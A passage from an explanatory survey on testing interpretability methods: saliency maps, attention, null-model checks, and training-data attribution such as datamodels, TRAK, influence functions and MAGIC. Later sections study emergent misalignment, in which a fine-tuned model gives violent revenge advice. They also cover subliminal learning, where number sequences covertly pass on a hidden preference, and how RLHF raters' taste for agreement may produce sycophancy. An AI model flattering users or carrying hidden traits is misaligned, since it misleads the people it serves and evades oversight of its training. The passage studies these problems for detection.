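At r = 0.5, a near-perfect model must be relying on the planted feature, so this share should be close to 100%. The chance of guessing at least 95% of the labels correctly on 200 test images is less than 1 in 10⁴³, so luck is not a realistic explanation.

The region has to include every place where an alteration could appear. If positive images have a watermark at the top and negative images have one at the bottom, a network can recognise a negative image by the absence of a watermark at the top.

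Randomising the labels also avoids a problem that Zhou and colleagues found in a 2020 study by Julius Adebayo and others. Adebayo's team trained a network to tell dogs from birds, using images in which the background matched the label perfectly, and treated any attribution to the animal as an error. But the network could reach high accuracy from either the animal or the background alone, so attribution to the animal might have been correct.

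### Results for images

The image tests used photographs of similar bird species and five alterations: blur, brightness change, hue shift, pixel noise and a watermark. Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks at r = 0.5, and 70% of them exceeded 95% accuracy. They then tested gradients, SmoothGrad, LIME, SHAP and GradCAM, which uses gradients at a late layer to score areas of the image.

None of the five methods consistently gave nearly all the attribution to the altered region. SHAP did best, with an average share of 69% when the region covered 40% of the image. Random scores would put 40% there. SHAP therefore gave about 3.3 times as much attribution per pixel inside the region as outside, which might be enough for a person to notice a watermark but is far from the correct answer.

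The presence of a watermark was often easier to detect than its absence, so a map could mislead people about why a network gave a negative answer. For most methods and alterations, the share of attribution given to the planted feature also did not clearly rise as a network became more accurate during training, although the network must have been relying more on that feature.

But some of the attribution outside the region may be correct. A network can tell whether part of a photograph is unusually dark by comparing it with the rest, and the unaltered pixels then act as a suppressor variable, like the heartbeat channel. This objection is weaker for watermarks because a network can recognise them without looking elsewhere. SHAP came closest to the expected behaviour on watermarks.

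Zhou and colleagues also raised r so that the original photograph helped to predict the label. The correct share is then less clear, so they calculated Shapley values for accuracy. A near-perfect classifier scores 1 with the planted region, 0.5 with no information and at most r with the rest of the photograph alone. The planted region's Shapley value is therefore at least

½[(1 − 0.5) + (1 − r)] = ½(1.5 − r)

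out of a total of 0.5, which is a share of at least 1.5 − r. At r = 0.8, for example, it should get at least 70%. SHAP's share fell as r rose for watermarks, but not for the other alterations. This doesn't prove that SHAP miscalculated, because SHAP divides up the output for one image while this benchmark divides up accuracy over a whole dataset.

### Attention and irrelevant words

Zhou and colleagues ran a similar test on attention weights, using 12,000 beer reviews with random labels. They changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. A network reached over 97% accuracy, which it could only do by using the articles. Yet it gave them 8.6% of its attention, barely more than their 7.9% share of the words.

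In a harder version, the articles in one half of each review matched the label, while those in the other half were set at random to either all "a" or all "the". The table gives the average share of attention over 11 training runs, with the share of words in brackets.

| Half that predicts the label | Predictive articles | Irrelevant articles | Other words |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 15.9% (4.1%) | 5.9% (3.8%) | 78.2% (92.1%) |
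| Second | 12.0% (3.8%) | about 12.6% (4.1%) | 75.4% (92.1%) |

When the articles in the second half predicted the label, the irrelevant articles got slightly more attention than the predictive ones. The results also varied greatly between runs. In one run with the predictive articles in the first half, almost all the attention fell on them, but the pattern disappeared when the researchers retrained the network.

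The network's design helps explain this. A recurrent layer passes information between neighbouring words in both directions before the network computes attention, so the representation of "beer" may already contain information about the article in front of it. Attention to a position therefore does not establish that the network relies on the word at that position.

Rationale models avoid part of this problem by first selecting some words and then classifying the review from those words alone, so nothing outside the selection can affect the classifier's answer. In the harder test, these models selected almost only articles, but one version often missed predictive articles and included irrelevant ones. A reader of its rationale would wrongly conclude that the irrelevant articles mattered.

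### Explanations of random networks

An older kind of test doesn't require knowing what a model uses. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reasoned that a saliency map can't explain what a network has learned if the map stays the same when the learning is gone. They removed the learning in two ways:

- **Random weights.** They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared the maps before and after.
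- **Random labels.** They shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorised over 95% of them. Its accuracy on new images was no better than chance. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

Gradients and GradCAM passed. Guided BackProp, which drops negative values while calculating the gradient, failed, as did a variant that combines it with GradCAM. Their maps hardly changed as the weights became random and resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model.

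Randomising the top layers scrambled the signs of Integrated Gradients' scores almost at once, but the outline of a bird remained visible in the map of scores after much more of the network was random. When the baseline is black, a black pixel matches it and scores zero whatever the network does, which preserves the shape of a white digit on a black background.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of the random-weights test depend on the images. It used pictures containing two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Plain gradients and Guided BackProp both highlighted the object that determined the label, and both produced visibly different maps for a random network. Guided BackProp had failed the original test in 2018 but passed this modified version.

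Researchers still use the original test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new image classifier and concludes from the large change in the maps that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". The test cannot establish this, because a method that used the weights only to seed a random number generator would also produce different maps for different networks.

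### The dead-salmon argument

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that appeared to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis had tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests, so some looked significant by chance.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that research on AI models has the same weakness. They passed 300 film-review sentences through a version of BERT (an early transformer language model) whose weights were entirely random. Several summary measures of its activations correlated significantly with whether a sentence was positive. A probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations, also predicted sentiment better than chance.

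Méloux and colleagues collect similar results for other methods, including saliency maps and sparse autoencoders, which search activations for interpretable features. Causal methods have a similar problem. Researchers often look for a circuit, a small part of a network that reproduces some behaviour. If two pathways can each produce the behaviour, a circuit containing either one will reproduce it, and the two circuits give incompatible accounts of how the network works. Méloux and colleagues also cite a 2025 proof by Sutter and colleagues that existing methods for matching a network to a high-level algorithm can find a match in random networks.

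They trace these failures to a lack of identifiability. A researcher can measure the effect of disabling one component, but this doesn't establish that the mechanism is located there, because another component might do the same job.

As a minimum safeguard, they propose comparing each finding with a null model, which keeps the network's architecture but destroys the computation that the finding is about:

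1. Choose a number that measures how well the explanation fits, such as a probe's accuracy.
2. Calculate it for the trained network.
3. Randomise the network B times and repeat the whole analysis each time.
4. Calculate

p = (1 + number of random networks that fit at least as well) / (B + 1)

Méloux and colleagues tried this on three probing tasks, with 20 random networks in each. Probes for sentiment beat random guessing at every layer of the trained BERT, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on random networks at any layer. Probes for parts of speech passed the test only in the middle layers. On Pythia-160m, a small language model, they kept the learned word embeddings and randomised only the later processing. By the final layers, probes for the location of named places still did better on the trained network than on the partly randomised ones, so training had added something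 beyond the embeddings.

With 20 random networks, p can't be lower than 1/21, or about 0.048, so the trained network passes at the 5% level only if it beats all 20. Correcting for tests on 12 layers by dividing the threshold by 12 would require at least 239 random networks. This limited power may partly explain the negative result for sentiment, and the advantage over random networks did grow in BERT's later layers.

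The salmon analogy is also imperfect because a random network, unlike a dead salmon shown photographs, does respond to its input. Its activations can preserve which words a sentence contains, and a probe can learn that "terrible" usually means a bad review. Deleting a word from the input also changes the network's output, and an attribution score could describe that change correctly. The error is to present these findings as evidence of what the network learned in training. Méloux and colleagues themselves regard the problem as deeper than the missing correction in the salmon study, and call the comparison with random networks "a very low bar".

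Their more ambitious proposal is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would specify which questions it should answer and how often each matters (μ), what form it may take (E), and how to measure its errors (D). The best explanation e is the one in E with the lowest average error:

L(e) = average over questions q drawn from μ of D(true answer to q, e's answer to q)

In ContextCite, a linear model is used to predict the effects of random deletions, and its error is the squared difference in log odds. The task is identifiable if only one permitted explanation has the lowest error. If two features are exact copies of each other in the data, the task is identifiable only if it also includes inputs where they differ.

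Méloux and colleagues also recommend reporting the range of explanations that fit nearly as well as the best one. This is sound advice, but the framework doesn't determine which questions matter, so two researchers who choose different questions can reach different explanations, each correct for its purpose.

### Predicting an intervention before running it

Instead of testing an attribution method on other networks, a researcher can test its scores on the model in question. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, make this a formal requirement called agreement. Let Δ̂ be the change in a model's output that the scores predict for some intervention, and Δ the change that occurs when someone runs it. The attribution agrees with the model, within a tolerance ξ, if

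|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ

Take the Shapley scores of 1/2 for the AND, OR and average functions. As predictions of the drop after deleting one input, they are exactly right for the average, but for AND and OR they pass only if ξ is at least 1/2. (The linear datamodelling score applies a related idea to training data, by checking whether scores predict the outputs of retrained models.)

Madsen and colleagues add a condition called validity, which requires that the model was trained to handle the altered inputs. This rules out the impossible inputs that filling in features independently can create.

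They work at Guide Labs, which built a language model called Steerling-8B to meet these conditions. Just before its output layer, the model splits its internal state into contributions from about 33,000 named concepts, contributions from about three times as many unnamed ones, and a residual. The output layer is linear, so the logit of each possible token, its score before conversion to a probability, is a sum:

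logit = named concepts + unnamed concepts + residual

If a concept contributes 1.3 to the logit, removing that contribution lowers the logit by 1.3. Agreement for concepts is therefore exact by construction, with ξ = 0.

This exactness is easier to achieve than it sounds. It requires holding the residual fixed. The residual is whatever remains after subtracting the concepts, so recalculating it would cancel the change. Also, any state that feeds a linear output layer can be split into an arbitrary vector and a remainder whose contributions add up exactly. Madsen and colleagues therefore also require that the concepts have accurate descriptions and account for enough of the output.

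The paper's measure attributed 85.1% of the prediction to concepts after initial training, 87.6% after a further stage and 89.3% after the model learned to follow instructions. These figures include the unnamed concepts, so they are not the share that a person can interpret. They also add up absolute values, so opposing contributions don't cancel. For example, if named concepts contribute 10 to a logit, unnamed ones −9 and the residual 1, the measure attributes 95% to concepts, although the residual supplies half of the final logit of 2.

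Interventions earlier in the network can fail even when there is agreement at the last step. Madsen and colleagues tried to steer the model's writing towards 72 concepts by adding each concept's vector at several layers. After initial training, roughly a third of the concepts never became active at any strength. The researchers attribute this to a failure of validity, since training had not included such additions. After they trained the model to respond to the additions, the average score for expressing the concept rose from 1.07 to 1.25 out of 2, and text quality rose from 0.97 to 1.06. These scores show that steering improved, but they don't measure whether the attribution predicted the size of each change.

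Steerling-8B uses Integrated Gradients to attribute its outputs to input tokens, with a mask symbol as the baseline. The model was trained to generate text by filling in masked tokens, so its training included masked inputs. This gives the mask an advantage over an arbitrary baseline. But the method also evaluates blends of the mask and the original token, which masking does not produce. Even with a mask baseline, the scores can fail to predict the effect of masking one token, as they do for AND and OR, if the method moves all the tokens from the mask to their real values together. Integrated Gradients usually does this.

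### Features that nobody planted

A failure on a planted feature is more informative than a success. The networks in the image tests could predict the label only from a feature that the researchers had planted, so the researchers knew where it was. A method that misses a watermark under those conditions may well miss a timestamp in a hospital's data. Finding the watermark, however, doesn't guarantee that the method will find something fainter. When Zhou and colleagues varied how visible their alterations were, no method reliably found the less visible ones, which people most need help to notice. SHAP's performance also depended heavily on the type of alteration, so a method that detects a watermark may not detect even another planted alteration, such as a shift in hue.

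Natural features also tend to overlap. A network may combine a timestamp with signs of disease, and then there is no single correct way to divide attribution between them. High-level features such as hostility don't occupy a fixed region, so researchers must decide which words count before they can test how much attribution falls inside a region.

Zhou and colleagues recommend that, before analysing the real model, developers train models that have to use known features and check that their chosen attribution method finds those features. The test is more informative when the planted feature resembles the suspected one. A hospital worried that its model relies on timestamps could plant small marks of varying size and contrast in its own X-rays. The test is still run on a different network from the one the hospital will use, so the result may not carry over.

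An agreement test can be run on the real network without planting a feature. If a saliency map gives the corner of an X-ray a score near zero, the developer can cover the corner and see whether the output changes. The test has to include low-scoring regions, because an artefact the map missed will be among them. If 1% of those regions have a large effect, a random sample of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 300 has a 95% chance. Covering one region at a time would still miss an artefact that appears in two places, if either copy alone is enough to produce the same output.

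## Attribution to training examples

A developer can learn how a trained network responds to an X-ray by covering part of the image, but not why training produced a network that responds that way. To find out, she has to ask how the output would differ if she had trained the network on different data.

Suppose the forum's moderation model gives a sarcastic but harmless message a score of 0.7, and the engineers suspect a batch of mislabelled training messages. To check, they could delete the batch, retrain the model and rescore the message. This is simpler in one respect than deleting part of an input, because nobody has to choose a baseline. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) point out in *Datamodels* that it is easy to leave out a training example but hard to "remove" a pixel. However, retraining takes a lot of computation, and *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025)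 notes that doing it without each example in turn is usually infeasible.

### Datamodels

A datamodel is a fitted function that predicts a model's output from the list of examples in its training set. Like ContextCite, it comes from a Lasso regression on random deletions, but here each deletion requires training a new model:

1. Choose a target input, such as a test photograph, and a fraction α.
2. Draw a random subset S that contains a fraction α of the training examples.
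3. Train a model from scratch on S.
4. Record its output on the target, f(S). Ilyas and colleagues used the margin, which is the logit for the correct class minus the highest logit for any other class.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times.
6. Regress the outputs on one column per training example, which is 1 if the subset contains that example and 0 if it doesn't. The coefficients are the attribution scores.

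Ilyas and colleagues applied this to CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes. They trained 300,000 networks on random halves of the data and another 1.5 million on random tenths. Each network trained on half the data took 17 seconds on one processor, so training all 300,000 this way would take about two months. The same networks can be used for every target, and each provides evidence about all 50,000 training images. A network trained without just one image would provide evidence about that image only, and the effect would usually be small compared with the chance differences between training runs.

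The researchers then drew new random subsets and found a correlation above 0.99 between the datamodels' predictions and the average output of 100 networks trained on each subset. This figure probably overstates the method's accuracy, because it pools many photographs. Some photographs are easy for every network, so a predictor that used only the average margin for each photograph would also do well. In a harder test, the datamodels predicted how much the margin would change when 10 to 1,280 chosen images were removed from the full training set. Predicted and actual changes had a correlation of 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on a collection of satellite images.

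Some outputs depend on very few training examples. Ilyas and colleagues estimated that, for about half of 300 test photographs, removing 250 or fewer specific training images (0.5% of the total) would make networks misclassify the photograph. When they retrained without the chosen images, the misclassification occurred for more than 90% of the 300 photographs.

### What a coefficient measures

Suppose a network recognises an unusual photograph only if its training set contains at least one of two identical images, A and B. Its output is 1 if the training set contains either image and 0 otherwise. Removing just one of them from the full training set doesn't change the output, because the other is still there.

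In the regression, A's coefficient is the average output of networks trained with A minus the average output of networks trained without it. With A, the output is always 1. Without A, it is 1 only if the subset contains B, which happens with probability α. (This treats images as entering the subset independently, which is very nearly true for a large training set.) So

coefficient of A = 1 − α

which is 0.5 if the subsets contain half the data and 0.1 if they contain 90% of it. The table adds two other cases.

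| The output is 1 if the training set contains | Effect of removing one from the full set | Coefficient at α = 0.1 | At α = 0.5 | At α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of two images | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Both of two images | 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| At least one of ten images | 0 | 0.39 | 0.002 | Almost 0 |

At α = 0.5, the coefficients are the same whether the network needs both images or only one, just as the Shapley values were the same for AND and OR.

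The choice of α also determines which predictions the datamodel gets right. To predict the effect of removing several images, we add up their coefficients. If either A or B is enough, removing both lowers the output by 1. The datamodel predicts this correctly at α = 0.5, but at α = 0.9 it predicts a drop of only 0.2. Removing A alone doesn't change the output, and here α = 0.9 gives the better prediction (a drop of 0.1 instead of 0.5).

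Small subsets are better at revealing large groups of interchangeable examples, because they often leave out nearly the whole group. For one test photograph, Ilyas and colleagues found that the datamodel based on subsets of 10% of the training data (α = 0.1) identified a set of near-duplicates that the one based on 50% subsets (α = 0.5) missed. Large subsets work better for outputs that depend on a few specific examples together, because a small subset rarely contains them all.

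The regression estimates the average effect of including an example across random subsets of a given size. This effect is causal because the researchers choose the subsets at random. Ilyas and colleagues prove that when each subset contains half the training set (α = 0.5) and there is no Lasso penalty, the coefficients match the average treatment effect up to a constant factor. Because the average depends on subset size, readers need to know α to interpret a coefficient.

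### The linear datamodelling score

No developer could afford to train a large language model 300,000 times, so researchers look for cheaper methods and need a way to compare them. The usual measure is the linear datamodelling score, which Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) defined in *TRAK*. It requires retraining only to test a method:

1. Use the method to give every training example i a score τᵢ for the chosen target.
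2. Draw new random subsets S₁, …, Sₘ, train a model on each and record the outputs f(Sⱼ).
3. Predict each output by adding up the scores of the examples in the subset: g(Sⱼ) = Σ τᵢ, over every i in Sⱼ.
4. Calculate the Spearman correlation between the outputs and the predictions. This is the correlation between their rankings, so it is 1 if the method puts the subsets in exactly the right order.

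In their main tests, Park and colleagues trained five models on each of 100 random halves of the training data and averaged the result over 2,000 targets.

The measure uses only rankings, so it ignores the size of the predicted effects. In the example of the two identical images, scores of 0.5 each and 0.1 each would rank the subsets in the same order and so do equally well. The agreement test that Madsen and colleagues propose is stricter in this respect because it compares the sizes of the predicted and actual changes. The measure also averages over random subsets, but an auditor usually wants to know about one group, such as all the examples from a suspicious source.

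### Influence functions and TRAK

Influence functions estimate the effect of an example without retraining. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied them to neural networks in 2017. Give every training example a weight of 1 in the training loss, then raise the weight of example zᵢ very slightly. The rate at which the output f changes is

influence of zᵢ = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(zᵢ, θ)

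where θ is the list of the model's parameters and L is the loss on an example. Reading from right to left, ∇L describes how the example pulls on the parameters. H, the Hessian, contains the second derivatives of the total training loss, and multiplying by its inverse converts the pull into a shift in the parameters, which is smaller in directions where the loss curves steeply. Finally, ∇f converts the shift into a change in the output. Removing an example lowers its weight from 1 to 0, so the predicted effect of removal is minus the influence.

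Suppose a model's single parameter is the average of 100 training values, and the model outputs that average. The average is 5 and one of the values is 25. With squared error as the loss, the formula gives this value an influence of (25 − 5)/100 = 0.2. Leaving it out would lower the average by 20/99, or about 0.202.

The formula works well for such simple models, but neural networks cause two problems. The Hessian of a model with a billion parameters has 10¹⁸ entries, so researchers have to approximate it. A common approximation, EK-FAC, replaces it with much smaller matrices. The derivation also assumes that training has reached a minimum of a bowl-shaped loss, but a neural network's loss doesn't have this shape.

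Influence functions also estimate a different quantity from datamodels. They describe the effect of a tiny change to the full training set. If either training example A or training example B is enough for the network to recognise a photograph, slightly reducing A's weight makes no difference while B is present, so A's influence is zero.

TRAK, the method that Park and colleagues introduced alongside their measure, simplifies the network before estimating influence:

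1. Approximate the network by a function that is linear in its parameters, near their trained values. Each example is then represented by its gradient, the list of derivatives of the output with respect to the parameters.
2. Compress each gradient with a random projection, which roughly preserves how similar the gradients are to one another. Call the result φ(z).
3. Treat the problem as a logistic regression on the compressed gradients, for which statisticians have a good formula for the effect of leaving out one example. In simplified form, the score of zᵢ for a target z is φ(z)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φ(zᵢ) (1 − pᵢ), where Φ contains the compressed gradients of all the training examples and pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to the correct label of zᵢ.
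4. Average over several models, each trained on a different random subset.
5. Set small scores to zero.

Because of the factor 1 − pᵢ, an example the model already predicts confidently gets a score near zero. In the fourth step, Park and colleagues train models on random subsets partly to deal with duplicated examples, since some models will see only one of the copies. On CIFAR-10 and a language task, they report that TRAK could be as accurate as datamodels with 100 to 1,000 times less computation. Earlier influence-function methods were considerably less accurate.

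### Attribution for a single training run

Two networks trained on the same data can behave differently because training involves chance, such as the random starting parameters and the order of the examples. For a prediction g of an output f, the expected squared error splits into two parts:

E[(g − f)²] = (g − E[f])² + Var(f)

The variance between training runs comes from chance, so a method that uses only the training data cannot remove it. Datamodels and TRAK therefore predict what a newly trained model would do on average. Someone investigating a particular model's mistake may instead want to know how that model would have turned out with different training data.

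*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) fixes the starting parameters, the order of the data and every other source of chance, so that the output depends only on the training data. There is then a definite answer to the question of what this model would have done without particular examples, which is a counterfactual question in Pearl's sense.

MAGIC calculates the influence function exactly instead of approximating the Hessian. It starts from the derivative of the output with respect to the final parameters and works backwards through every step of training. At each step, it calculates how the weights of the examples in that step affected the output, then adds up these contributions.

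Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC by removing random sets of training examples and retraining. With 1% of the data removed, its linear datamodelling score was 0.96 on CIFAR-10, compared with about 0.25 for the best earlier method. On Gemma-2B, a small language model that they fine-tuned on instructions, MAGIC scored 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than chance. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes accurately, whereas TRAK and EK-FAC got the order of magnitude wrong. The comparison is somewhat unfair to TRAK, which averages over several models instead of describing one.

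Accuracy falls as more training data is removed, up to the 20% tested, because MAGIC extrapolates linearly from the full training set. Removing a random 1% is also a poor test of how a method handles duplicates. The removed data includes both A and B only about once in 10,000 draws, so the test will almost never detect the error in a method that gives each a score of zero.

For one target, MAGIC takes three to five times as long as training the model, or 15 minutes on CIFAR-10. TRAK and EK-FAC were 20 to 100 times slower there. But MAGIC has to repeat the calculation for every target, so 1,000 targets would take as long as 3,000 to 5,000 training runs, while the time for TRAK and EK-FAC stays roughly constant.

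MAGIC also requires training to be smooth, meaning that small changes in the weights of examples have steady effects. Many standard training procedures aren't smooth. Researchers can train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but MAGIC then can't attribute anything to the data used in those steps. MAGIC also has to retrace the training run, so an outside auditor who has only the finished model can't use it.

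### Small models as stand-ins for large ones

A developer could save money by attributing a small model's behaviour and assuming that the results hold for a large one. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) tested whether training data affect models of different sizes in the same way. They trained language models of several sizes on ten different training sets, such as Wikipedia alone, and measured each model's loss on six test sets.

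The losses of models with 57 million parameters were highly correlated with those of models with 760 million, although the small models used 175 times less computation. The correlation held even on tasks where the small models did no better than guessing. The smallest models, which used 370 times less computation, still predicted the large models' losses well on four of the test sets, but less well on SQuAD and TriviaQA, two question-answering datasets.

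These correlations compare whole training sets, and each is based on only ten. Khaddaj and colleagues also tested scores for individual examples, using TRAK on image classifiers. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, TRAK scores from the largest networks predicted those networks' outputs with a linear datamodelling score of 0.21. TRAK scores from networks up to 1,000 times smaller reached 0.19. Using a smaller network therefore made little difference, but even the largest networks' own scores predicted their outputs poorly, which left little room for a drop. Khaddaj and colleagues acknowledge that better attribution methods might not carry over between network sizes in the same way.

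The main limitation for safety is that the experiments measured only average loss and classification outputs. As with AttriBoT, a small model can't substitute for a large one if it doesn't share the large model's unusual behaviour.

### From single answers to behaviours

Developers of language models often want to explain a general tendency rather than one answer. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) argues that influence functions are poorly suited to this because they start from the exact wording of an answer and tend to pick out training examples with similar wording.

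Their alternative uses a direction in the model's internal activations that researchers associate with a trait, such as "evil". In the influence formula, they replace ∇f, the gradient for a particular answer, with the gradient of the activation along that direction. The scores then estimate how each training example affects that activation.

They tested this on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes it behave badly in general. They used four datasets, each half benign and half harmful, and ranked the examples with several methods. They then retrained the models after removing either the highest-ranked or the lowest-ranked examples, and had another language model rate how evil the results were on a scale from 0 to 100.

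Removing the highest-scoring examples greatly reduced the ratings, and Concept Influence worked better than ordinary influence functions. Training on only the top 10% to 20% of examples could make a model more evil than training on all of them. For insecure code, training on the full dataset produced a rating of about 1, and training on the selected examples produced a rating about ten times as high.

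A method that only measures how strongly each example activates the direction was about 20 times faster. It often did well, but it sometimes failed completely on a dataset of mathematical mistakes, which look nothing like evil. On real conversations between people and assistants, this faster method did best. Fine-tuning on all the conversations raised the evil rating from about 0.5 to 2.3, but fine-tuning on the 5% that the method ranked safest gave a rating of 0.8 with no loss of ability. Some of this improvement may come from using less data, since the ratings rose with the amount of training.

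These tests show that a ranking is useful for filtering, but they don't show that each score is accurate. On three of the four datasets, the scores from Concept Influence and ordinary influence functions correlated at only 0.37 to 0.45, yet filtering with either method reduced the evil ratings.

Kowal and colleagues also grouped training examples by concept, using features from a sparse autoencoder. They asked a misaligned model how to get revenge, and it answered with violent advice that also mentioned identity checks and speech laws. Influence functions ranked groups about topics such as legal terms and tax relief highest. Concept Influence ranked groups about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime highest, and these came almost entirely from the harmful half of the data. Removing the top groups from Concept Influence also reduced the evil rating more than removing the top groups from influence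 functions.

### Which property of an example mattered

*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that the distinctive use of data attribution is explanation, because the examples that most influenced a model are not necessarily the best ones to train it on next. But the explanation is partial, since a score estimates how much an example mattered without identifying which of its properties mattered or what the model learned from it.

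Suppose removing one training message lowers the moderation model's score for the sarcastic message from 0.7 to 0.4. The training message was long, hostile and sarcastic, and it contained the word "idiot". The model may have learned that sarcasm is abusive, or that long messages are, or that a phrase the two messages share is. Removing the message removes all these properties at once, so they are perfectly collinear and more retraining won't separate them.

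Labelling a group of examples by concept doesn't solve this problem. If removing the examples about slavery makes a model less evil, the cause could be their topic, their contemptuous tone or the opinions they express. An engineer could separate these by rewriting the examples, perhaps to keep the topic but change the opinions, then retraining the model to see whether the effect remains. That would be an experiment on a property of the data, although rewriting could change other properties too.

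### Subliminal learning

The hardest case for anyone who explains a model's behaviour by reading its training data is subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and others reported in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. Tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, and ask it to continue sequences of random numbers.
2. Discard every response that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
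3. Fine-tune a "student" model on the remaining sequences, without mentioning cats.
4. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student sometimes answers "cat", although nothing in its training data refers to animals. A search for training text that resembles the answer would therefore miss the examples that caused it. Steerling-8B's data attribution tool uses this kind of search. Madsen and colleagues say the tool doesn't estimate the effect of removing an example, which they think would take too much computation for their model.

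The preference seems to pass through a small part of the data. Schrodi and others found in 2025 that teachers with different favourite animals produce nearly identical sequences when they always choose the most likely token. The sequences differ only at scattered points, called divergence tokens, and excluding these from training largely prevents the effect. But finding them requires comparing teachers with different preferences, and a developer who receives a suspicious dataset may not have such teachers.

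Influence functions might work here because they don't need other teachers or depend on what the text means. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* on three models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, using three animals for each. They ranked the training data by its estimated influence on naming the target animal, trained students on different tenths of the ranking, and asked each student for its favourite animal 200 times.

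The results depended heavily on the case. For Qwen2.5-3B and dogs, training on the 10% of tokens that EK-FAC ranked highest produced as strong a preference as training on all of them. For the same model and elephants, the ranking was much less informative. EK-FAC separated influential tokens from the rest to some degree in all nine cases, but when it ranked whole sequences, the separation was indistinguishable from zero in three. Two simpler methods, based on how closely the gradients of the training data align with those of the target answers, had no significant effect in more than a third of the settings.

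The signs of the scores could also be wrong. In some cases, the tokens with the most negative EK-FAC scores, which should have weakened the preference, produced it about as strongly as those with the most positive scores. Weckbecker and colleagues didn't find a consistent explanation for why the methods worked in some settings but not others.

Even a perfect ranking would be a list of numbers such as 378 and 232, and nobody could tell from reading them that training on them makes a model prefer dogs, or how. The researchers could produce the ranking only because they already knew which animal to ask about, whereas a developer who had not noticed the preference would have no output to attribute.

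The effect of the data also depends on how the student learns from it. Nief and colleagues studied LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to them. The correction's rank limits how complex it can be. With Qwen2.5-7B, a preference for cats passed to the student most strongly at rank 8 and a preference for eagles at rank 64. When they fine-tuned all the weights instead, the transfer disappeared.

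The instructions at the start of the conversation also mattered. After fine-tuning at rank 32 on data from a teacher that favored wolves, the student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when the conversation began with the same standard instructions as in training. Without those instructions, it did so in 13%, not far above the original model's 9%. The same number sequences can therefore have a large influence or almost none, so an attribution score for them holds only for a particular training method and prompt. It is less certain whether the effect always depends on LoRA, because Cloud's team found it most reliably in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

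## From preference data to sycophancy

Researchers can look in the training data for a pattern that could have taught the model its behaviour, instead of tracing an output back to individual training examples. A common explanation of sycophancy is based on such a pattern. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or praise its user when it shouldn't, for example by endorsing a false belief.

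Many developers train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to predict which one they will prefer. The developers then train the chatbot to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The explanation of sycophancy is a chain of four claims:

1. Human raters prefer responses that agree with the user.
2. The reward model learns this preference.
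3. Training with the reward model amplifies it.
4. As a result, the chatbot that people use flatters them.

The claim that raters prefer agreement and the claim that this preference makes a chatbot flatter users each need their own evidence. Raters could prefer agreement even if the chatbot's flattery came mainly from the text in its initial training data.

### Raters prefer agreement

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this preference in HH-RLHF, a dataset of human choices that Anthropic released. They took 15,000 random pairs of responses from the part of the dataset about helpfulness:

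1. GPT-4 compared the two responses in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's stated beliefs. (The appendix lists 24, perhaps because the main text counts two of them as one.)
2. The researchers set each feature φᵢ to 1 if response A had more of it, −1 if response B did, and 0 for a tie.
3. They fitted a logistic regression for the probability that the human rater preferred A:

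P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Σ αᵢφᵢ))

The regression is Bayesian and gives the coefficients αᵢ a Laplace prior centred on zero with a scale of 0.01. Under this prior, the average size of a coefficient is 0.01, which would move a 50% chance by only a quarter of a percentage point. The prior pulls every coefficient towards zero, and the most probable coefficients are those a Lasso penalty would give. With 15,000 pairs, the pull is modest, at roughly 0.05 (just over one percentage point) for a feature that differs within half the pairs and is uncorrelated with the rest.

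The regression predicted the rater's choice on 71.3% of 1,000 held-out pairs. A 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data had reached about 72%. The margin of error with 1,000 pairs is about 3 points, so the two accuracies are indistinguishable. That is a good result for a formula with two dozen coefficients, but it doesn't show that the reward model uses the same features.

Single features changed the probability that a response was preferred by up to about 6 percentage points. An increase from 50% to 56% corresponds to a coefficient of 0.24, or an odds ratio of 1.27. If the other features gave a response a 90% chance of being preferred, the same coefficient would raise it only to 92%.

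Matching the user's beliefs was among the most predictive features, and truthfulness also raised a response's predicted chance of winning. GPT-4 had judged separately whether a response matched the beliefs a user stated and those the user implied. The estimated coefficients of these two features had a correlation of −0.3, the strongest of any pair, which is a sign of collinearity, so Sharma and colleagues reported the two features' combined effect. Combining them is reasonable, but it gives belief-matching an advantage in the ranking, because friendliness, politeness and empathy also overlap and are listed separately.

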